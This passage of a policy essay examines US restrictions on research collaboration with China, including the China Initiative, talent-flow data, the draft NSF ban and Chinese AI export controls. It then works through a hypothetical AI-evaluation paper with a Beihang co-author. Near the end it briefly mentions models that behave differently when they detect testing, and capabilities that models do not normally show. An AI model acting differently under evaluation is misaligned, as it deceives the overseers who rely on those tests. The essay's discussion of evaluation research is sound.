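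Republicans immediately objected to the decision. Grassley (2022), the senior Republican on the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Olsen that China was "undoubtedly the top source" of espionage investigations. That is a good argument for pursuing spies but has little bearing on the grant cases. Emily Weinstein, then an analyst at CSET, had already proposed separating the two kinds of case. Axios quoted her argument that lumping Lieber's case in with espionage "does more harm than good".

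Congress has not restored the programme, despite repeated attempts. Chu and Hirono, two Democratic members who opposed it, wrote that Congress had rejected language to revive it in each of the previous two years. In September 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34–28 to advance a spending package whose accompanying report directed the Justice Department to restore the policies (Samson 2026, *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*). Lawmakers removed the instruction in January 2026 after opposition from, among others, more than 1,000 academics and their supporters (Chemistry World, *Bid to resurrect US government’s controversial ‘China Initiative’ fails*).

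The department can still investigate professors without a named programme. In June 2026 Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who now defends scientists, described a "China Initiative 2.0", with a "large uptick" in federal and state investigations of researchers with links to China (Seth 2026, *‘China Initiative 2.0’*). Some of his clients had had their homes searched and others had been stopped at the border, but most of the investigations had not led to charges. Fisher sees only the people who call him, so his account is weak evidence of the total number of investigations. But it shows why counting prosecutions understates the pressure on researchers, since a search can frighten a whole university department without appearing in a court database.

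### Fear, and who actually left

In the best-known survey of that fear, Xie and colleagues questioned 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022. They found that 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 65 percent worried about collaborating with China, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying again, and 84 percent of that group said this was because they feared legal liability for mistakes on forms. Engineers and computer scientists were especially likely to want to avoid grants.

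These percentages are probably too high for the whole population. The Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group that Chen's supporters had founded after his arrest, distributed the survey through its members and through professional and alumni associations, and people who felt threatened had more reason to answer. The researchers acknowledged that the likely biases would exaggerate the results. The survey also ran during a wave of anti-Asian hostility, and 65 percent of respondents gave hate and violence as a reason for feeling unsafe, almost as many as the 67 percent who gave government investigations. Even if the true share avoiding federal grants were half what the survey found, it would be a serious loss. But people who think about leaving may not leave, and 89 percent of respondents still wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

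The same team searched a large publication database for scientists with Chinese surnames who had published their first paper at a US institution and later switched to Chinese affiliations. They concluded that the flow back to China had accelerated after 2018, although their yearly counts make that conclusion look less certain.

| Year | Departures, engineering and computer science | Departures, all fields | Growth over three years, all fields |
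|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 85 | 490 | 65% |
| 2015 | 110 | 715 | 46% |
| 2018 | 196 | 1,062 | 49% |
| 2021 | 298 | 1,490 | 40% |

More scientists left in 2021 than in any earlier year, and the increase since 2018 was the largest in absolute terms. In percentage terms, though, departures grew slightly more slowly after the Initiative began than before it. If departures had kept rising by the same number each year as from 2015 to 2018, about 1,409 scientists would have left in 2021, 81 fewer than actually did. If they had kept rising at the same percentage rate, about 1,577 would have left, 87 more than actually did. The Initiative therefore appears to have increased departures under the first projection and reduced them under the second.

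The count for 2021 may also be inflated. The method dates a departure to the first paper after a scientist's last use of a US affiliation, and the data stop in December 2021. Someone who published from Beijing in 2021 and from Boston in 2022 would therefore count as having left, while someone who did the same a few years earlier would not. But the count may also miss scientists who decided to leave, because the pandemic made moving difficult and someone who made that decision in 2021 might not publish from China until 2023. The departure counts are good evidence of a long-running flow to China, but they do not reliably measure how much the Initiative added to it.

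### Politics, the pandemic and China's pull

A stronger approach compares people or countries that the same events affected differently. *The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science*, by Ruixue Jia and colleagues, uses this approach to study the foreign-influence investigations that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) began in 2018. It follows more than 113,000 American scientists from 2010 to 2021 and compares those who had worked with Chinese partners with those who had worked with partners in other countries. After the investigations began, the first group's output fell relative to the second's, and the decline was larger when papers were weighted by their impact. It was also larger in fields that relied heavily on NIH money, as one would expect if the investigations caused it.

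A general collapse in travel can't easily explain the gap, because both groups had foreign partners, but China's unusually long border closure might explain some of it. The study also mainly covers the life sciences, where a stalled partnership can mean losing samples or access to patients, while an AI researcher who loses a Chinese co-author usually still has the code.

*Changes in co-publication patterns among China, the European Union* (Wagner and Cai, 2022) compares joint publications across all fields. Papers written jointly by US and Chinese institutions fell from 2.71 percent of the world's publications in 2019 to 2.36 percent in 2021. From 2016 to 2021, papers with American partners fell from 12 percent of China's output to 8 percent, while the share with European partners held steady. This contrast is useful because it accounts for the growth of Chinese science, which would have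 pushed down both shares.

Wagner and Cai also argued from timing, since the decline began in 2019, before the pandemic. This evidence is less clear, because joint papers peaked as a share of the world's internationally co-authored papers in 2019 and fell in 2020, when most fields also saw their sharp drop. But papers usually appear a year or more after the work starts, so many of the collaborations missing from the 2020 figures would have begun in 2018 or 2019. This lag makes politics a more plausible cause than it appears from the publication dates alone.

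None of this evidence isolates the effect of the China Initiative. The US government tightened visas for Chinese students and scholars in 2018, the year the programme started, and in 2020 the number of student visas fell to about a tenth of its earlier level. European universities did not face these visa rules, so the comparison with Europe reflects the combined effect of visa restrictions and prosecutions.

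Some of the decline may reflect changes in authors' affiliations rather than lost collaboration. The share of joint papers with authors who had posts in both countries also fell, and when such an author gives up the second post, the same research can stop counting as international. Kitajima and Okamura (2023), in *Evolving landscape of US-China science collaboration*, used a different database and tracked researchers' affiliations as well as papers. They also found that the two countries drew together rapidly and then began to separate. Their results make it unlikely that the separation is a quirk of one database, but changes in affiliation would affect both of their measures.

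China's own pull is harder to rule out. The yearly number of departures nearly tripled between 2010 and 2018, before the Initiative began, while China was investing heavily in its universities. The best evidence against pull as the whole explanation comes from *Building a Wall Around Science* (2024), by Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and colleagues, who used CVs and publication records. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese students became 16 percent less likely to enter an American doctoral programme, and those who did enter became 4 percent less likely to stay after graduating. Both groups became more likely to go to another English-speaking country, whereas one would expect them to have gone to China if better laboratories there had been the main attraction.

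The period studied ended before the pandemic, so the pandemic cannot explain the result either. But it began two years before the Initiative, so the result concerns political tension in general. The team also found that Chinese scientists cited American work much less, while American scientists cited Chinese work as much as before, and that the productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States fell by 2 to 6 percent. Part of the decline in exchange therefore came from scientists in China making less use of openly published American research, which American prosecutors had not intended.

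### AI researchers who stay, and those who never come

For AI, people usually cite *stay rates* first, the share of foreign graduates or researchers still in the host country after a given number of years. These rates are high. CSET found in *The Long-Term Stay Rates of International STEM PhD Graduates* (2022) that about 77 percent of foreigners who earned American science and engineering doctorates between 2000 and 2015 still lived in the country in early 2017, including about 90 percent of Chinese graduates. Xie and colleagues gave a similar figure of 87 percent, but according to their supplement it measures how many graduates *intended* to stay, so CSET's figure is better.

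Most leading Chinese AI researchers have also stayed. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, checked on 100 top Chinese researchers who were at American institutions when they published at the 2019 NeurIPS conference, and found that 87 were still at American institutions. With a sample of 100, the margin of error is about seven points either way, but even 80 percent would be hard to describe as an exodus. Famous departures, such as that of Song-Chun Zhu, who left UCLA and now leads an AI institute at Peking University, are not typical.

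These results don't cover people who never arrived. Suppose that 100 Chinese students a year used to start American doctorates in AI and that 90 of them stayed. With the changes that Flynn, Glennon and colleagues measured across the sciences, only 84 would start and about 86 percent of them would stay, leaving 72 or 73. The stay rate would fall by only about four percentage points, but the country would gain about a fifth fewer researchers each year, mostly because of students who never start and so aren't counted in the stay rate.

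It also takes years to show. A student who chose Toronto over Stanford in 2019 would have finished a doctorate around 2024 or 2025, so the Carnegie group, all of whom were already established by 2019, could remain almost intact while fewer students came up behind them. The fall in total enrolment is consistent with this. The Institute of International Education counted about 372,000 Chinese students in the United States in 2019–20 and about 266,000 in 2024–25. That total includes undergraduates in every subject, and the pandemic and cost surely account for part of the fall, so it is only a rough guide to doctoral students in AI.

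Meanwhile, China has been keeping more of the people it trains. MacroPolo, a think tank that studied the Chinese economy, traced the careers of leading AI researchers through NeurIPS papers. Between 2019 and 2022, the share with a first degree from China rose from 29 to 47 percent. The share working in China rose from 11 to 28 percent, while the share working in the United States fell from 59 to 42 percent. These shifts could have happened with almost no one leaving an American job, because China was producing many more researchers and a larger share of them were starting their careers at home.

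*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (2025), by Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution, examines the careers of more than 200 researchers who wrote papers for DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models startled American investors in early 2025. More than half had never studied or worked outside China. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution, and most of those had returned to China. American policy could have affected the first group only by making them want to come to the United States. Visa officers, prosecutors and university recruiters can most directly affect the second group, which was a minority even at a company that American policymakers regard as a leading rival.

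## What do the rules allow now, and how should an AI researcher decide?

Since the China Initiative ended, the US government has increasingly relied on the conditions it attaches to research money. An American AI researcher can still legally write a paper with a colleague at almost any Chinese university, including many on the restricted-party lists. Separate rules determine whether she can use a federal grant for the work, and those rules will probably change in 2027.

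### The NSF ban is still a draft

NSF's *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, a letter of 8 July 2026, announced that the agency's money would no longer pay for research with organisations on a set of restricted-party lists, or with their employees. A project's senior and key personnel (the lead scientists and others whose CVs go into the proposal) would also not be allowed to hold a post at a listed organisation or accept its research money during the grant. They and a university official would have to certify compliance when submitting a proposal.

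*US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that NSF previously judged such partnerships case by case. NSF now considers no safeguards sufficient when the partner is on one of the lists, and it wants its policy to match the Pentagon's. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, called the ban "commendable and commonsense" and urged every other agency to follow.

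The ban was not in force on 4 December, when *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (McKenzie, 2026) still described the restrictions as proposed. NSF has tied the ban to a new grant handbook and took comments on a second draft until 27 November. It aims to issue the handbook in the early to middle part of the fiscal year that began in October, which suggests the first half of 2027. A change of leadership could delay the handbook, since NSF's acting head leaves at the end of December and the Senate has not confirmed a successor.

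The second draft already addresses some objections. FASEB (2026), a federation of 21 American biology societies, thanked NSF for tying the ban to named lists and for protecting conferences and exchanges in which scientists share information openly and reciprocally. But McKenzie reported that research groups told NSF the restrictions could still make compliance harder and discourage collaborations that benefit the United States.

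Much of the difficulty arises because the July letter did not define "collaboration". The University of Kentucky's *Forthcoming NSF Research Security Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* warned researchers that NSF seemed to favour a broad reading that might include co-authorship. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *General Research Security Requirements* told researchers there to assume that the term covers both co-authorship and sharing unpublished results in a joint project. Universities have good reason to be cautious, because no single paper is worth risking their NSF funding, which for Kentucky was $37.3 million in the 2026 fiscal year.

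Certification is another reason for caution. The law firm Steptoe pointed out in *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* that a false certification could bring penalties under the False Claims Act, even if the university was reckless rather than dishonest. In August the Association of American Universities asked NSF to require universities to certify only what they can verify. Its memo, enclosed with Northwestern University's *Comments on U.S. National Science Foundation Proposal/Award Information* (2026), made this argument about foreign talent programmes, which a professor can join without telling anyone. The same problem arises when a professor's co-author has a second job that neither of them mentions.

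The White House budget office has proposed stricter grant rules for all agencies. They would bar federal money for joint research with "covered" countries unless a statute or an agency head expressly allowed it, according to the American Physical Society's *Comment on Office of Management and Budget proposed rule*. Knott (2026) reported in *NSF Walks Back Changes to Grant Rules* that NSF removed the parts of its own draft that it had modelled on the White House plan, and that Congress has blocked further work on that plan until 11 December. The block comes from a temporary spending law, according to AIP's *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026), so it could soon lapse.

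### The Pentagon, Congress and Beijing

The Pentagon already limits funding for work with institutions on its Section 1286 list. In August 2026 it ordered 30 American universities to audit their ties to listed institutions and to organisations associated with rebranded Confucius Institutes, which are Chinese-sponsored language and culture centres. It told them to assess whether sensitive research was exposed and to end problematic partnerships. Universities that failed to comply could lose eligibility for federal research money.

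According to *DoD Orders 30 Universities to Audit Foreign Research Collaborations* (Braverman, Schroeder and Tom, 2026), the public announcement came on 17 August and the reports were due on 31 August. It puts the list at about 130 institutions, mostly Chinese, with others in Russia and Iran. The universities reported directly to the department, and no results appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell how many partnerships ended or whether any had done harm. The short deadline probably encouraged universities to drop doubtful partners rather than investigate them. Braverman and colleagues, who are lawyers, advised universities not to end partnerships automatically and to record why they were keeping lower-risk ones.

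Congress has been less willing to restrict research than the House committee would like. Moolenaar's SAFE Research Act would have denied federal science funding to researchers who worked with a broad class of Chinese institutions. The House put it in its defence bill in 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final law that December. The law has a narrower section on Pentagon-funded work involving Section 1286 institutions. A separate Senate bill, S.4525, will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. If it lapses, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a Senate led by Democrats.

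China is also tightening its rules. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) added that until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance.

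This exemption looks narrower than the US fundamental research exclusion, which covers work that researchers intend to publish. The Chinese draft exempts work they have already published. A scientist in Beijing who sends unpublished code to a co-author in Boston might therefore need to register the transfer if the code falls under one of the 23 headings. American professors are unlikely to know this, and their Chinese colleagues would bear the legal risk.

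### Ban the institution, review the project or sort by topic?

The NSF plan is a ban by institution. Its main advantage is that a professor can usually check in advance whether a partner is on a list, without having to judge the military value of her own work, which she may be badly placed to do. This approach also makes sense for partners such as weapons laboratories, with which almost any collaboration would be unwise.

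The same ban is much too broad for a large university. It would treat a Beihang linguist like a Beihang missile engineer, while a group doing military work at an unlisted university would escape it. The US government also drew up many of the lists for other purposes. 胡 (2026), in *正听丨NSF涉华实体禁令严重损害中美科技合作*, a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, objected that the Entity List does not restrict joint publication of open research, and that another of the lists only keeps companies out of the Pentagon's supply chain. That is a fair description of the lists, but it doesn't make the ban unlawful, because a funder can refuse to pay for work that the law allows. Still, NSF is relying on judgements other agencies made about trade and procurement, not scientific papers.

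Reviewing each project avoids this bluntness. Officials can approve a study of translation software and refuse one on radar, or approve a project on condition that the partner gets no access to a certain dataset. NSF has not entirely given up on the idea. Its first draft of the handbook included a trial of a framework called TRUST, under which risky proposals could go through a risk-reduction process instead of being returned unreviewed, according to the University of Michigan's *NSF Releases Request for Information Regarding Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures*.

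The cost of reviewing proposals may be modest. If 1,000 proposals a year needed ten hours each, about six full-time reviewers could handle them. A more serious problem is that reviewers may not know what a Chinese laboratory does or who pays for it. They also have an incentive to refuse, because a harmful approval can end up in a congressional report while nobody hears about a useful project they turned down. Over time, case-by-case review could in effect become a ban, with slow and unpredictable decisions.

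Sorting by research topic would focus attention on what might leak. The Quincy Institute's version, "smart openness", puts fields into tiers by sensitivity. Scientists in the open tiers could work with anyone, and the government would concentrate on a few dangerous subjects. The reasoning is close to that behind Reagan's 1985 directive, and this approach would spare most researchers a lot of paperwork.

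AI fits badly into such tiers because its methods are so general. A sensitive tier that included all "AI" would cover much of modern science, while one that included only "military AI" would miss most of the methods that armies use. The tiers would work better if officials defined sensitive topics by application, such as guiding weapons or breaking into computer networks, and revised the definitions often. But sorting by topic alone would still allow a harmless-looking project with a weapons laboratory, so officials also need a short list of banned partners.

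### AI safety is the hard case

AI safety research tries to stop AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. The case for working with a rival is strongest here, because an accident with an American or Chinese system could hurt people in the other country. But some safety research also makes systems more capable. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, came partly from safety researchers and helped make chatbots commercially useful.

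*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Ben Bucknall and colleagues, examines whether joint work in a given area would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. Bucknall and colleagues judged two areas favorably by these criteria: verification mechanisms, which let one party check another's claims about its AI systems, and shared protocols, which are agreed procedures for handling AI safely.

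Verification is a good candidate for joint work because, unlike most research, it needs both sides to take part. A scheme for checking that both countries are keeping an agreement is useless unless both trust it, and Chinese engineers will trust a scheme more if they helped design it and tried to break it. Someone who knows a scheme thoroughly may also know how to cheat it, but designers can reduce that risk by choosing methods that stay secure when everyone knows how they work, as cryptographers do.

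Evaluations, the tests that measure what an AI system can do or how it behaves, are harder to classify. Both countries gain from a shared test of whether a model misleads its users. A test of whether a model can help make a pathogen is riskier to share, because the questions may themselves be dangerous and the researchers may have to find ways to draw out abilities the model does not normally show. A rival would also learn from the results how capable the model is and which safeguards fail. Researchers could share the general method and keep the questions and scores private, but outsiders would then find it harder to check the work.

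A ban based on institution doesn't make these distinctions. The NSF plan would treat a paper on verification and a paper on radar the same way if each had a Beihang co-author. It would allow a paper on drawing out a model's hacking skills if the partner's university was not on any list.

### Working through one paper

Suppose an American computer scientist has an NSF grant to study AI evaluation and wants to write a paper on whether models behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. What she may do depends partly on whether an act breaks the law, breaks the terms of her grant, or is left to her and her university to judge.

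| Act | December 2026 | If the NSF ban applies to her grant |
|---|---|---|
| Sending Beihang a controlled chip without a licence | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Knowingly hiding a Beihang post from NSF, where it could affect a funding decision | Unlawful and a breach of the grant | Unlawful and a breach of the grant |
| Holding a declared, unpaid post at Beihang | Judgement, if NSF and her university accept it | Breach of the grant |
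| Writing an NSF-funded paper with a Beihang co-author | Judgement, if NSF and her university accept it | Very probably a breach of the grant |
| Writing the paper with a Beihang co-author and no federal money | Judgement | Judgement |

Her first choice of co-author works at Beihang, so she should start with how the project would be funded. The ban does not yet apply, but a project that starts now may not produce a paper until late 2027, and Steptoe found it unclear whether NSF would apply the ban to existing grants. She could use other funds, as long as no NSF money supports the project. If her NSF grant pays for her student's salary or the computing time, the paper is NSF-funded even if the acknowledgements don't mention the grant. Pentagon or NASA money would bring further restrictions.

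Next she should find out what her colleague's own laboratory at Beihang does and who funds it. The university's place on the Entity List doesn't make co-authorship illegal, but if the laboratory works on weapons, she should decline even if a lawyer would approve the collaboration.

The project's content is reassuring if they test openly released models and plan to publish everything. It would be less reassuring if they began measuring how well the models attack computer networks, so she and her co-author should agree at the start that such a change would require a new review.

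Access to unpublished material matters more than the co-author's name on the paper. She should not give him an account on her university's computing cluster or let him use an unreleased model that a company has lent her, which the fundamental research exclusion would not cover. Private test questions should stay private too, because a test loses its value once the answers get into training data. If they work only with public models and code that they are about to release, he learns little that readers won't learn a few months later.

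She should tell her university's research security office before exchanging drafts, and keep a written record of its answer. She should also declare any title, travel money or research support from Beihang. The University of Rochester's *NSF Policy Restricting Collaborations with Certain Foreign Entities* warned staff that the ban would apply to unpaid and voluntary posts, so even an honorary professorship could cause trouble.

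Her students may have the least protection. A tenured professor can probably survive a long inquiry, but a doctoral student on a visa may not. The China Initiative also gave Chinese-born scientists reason to worry. She should ask each student privately and offer an equally good project to anyone who would rather stay out. A student who speaks Chinese should not become the informal go-between. She also should not keep Chinese-born colleagues off the paper for their own safety without asking them. Choosing people by national origin may be unlawful discrimination, and the NSF ban depends on listed institutions, not on where anyone was born.

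On balance, she should not start the Beihang paper on her NSF grant. If she has other money and her university agrees, the paper is defensible. Otherwise, she can publish the test and let the Beihang group use it independently. The two groups would not get to debate the design together, but that loss is tolerable because the test and the models are public.

If her co-author instead works at a university that is not listed under its own name, the NSF ban would not automatically exclude him, but checking the partner takes longer. A list may name one laboratory or affiliate of a university rather than the whole institution, and RPI gives Sichuan University as an example. English names can hide defence work, so she should ask the research security office to search for the laboratory's Chinese name, and she should look at the addresses and funders on his earlier papers.

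A second job or a new one could change the answer, because the ban covers employees of listed organisations. The University of Rochester told its researchers that if a former student or postdoc moved to a listed institution, they could no longer work together on an NSF-funded project, even one that began before the move. She should check his affiliations again before submitting the paper. If he wants to acknowledge money from a listed organisation, RPI advises consulting the university first.

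She should apply the same limits on content and access as she would with Beihang, because an unlisted university can do military work too. Disclosure is just as important. Her students should have the same freedom to refuse, since a border officer may not distinguish between listed and unlisted Chinese universities. If the checks find no defence work, no listed employer and no undeclared money, she should write the paper with him.
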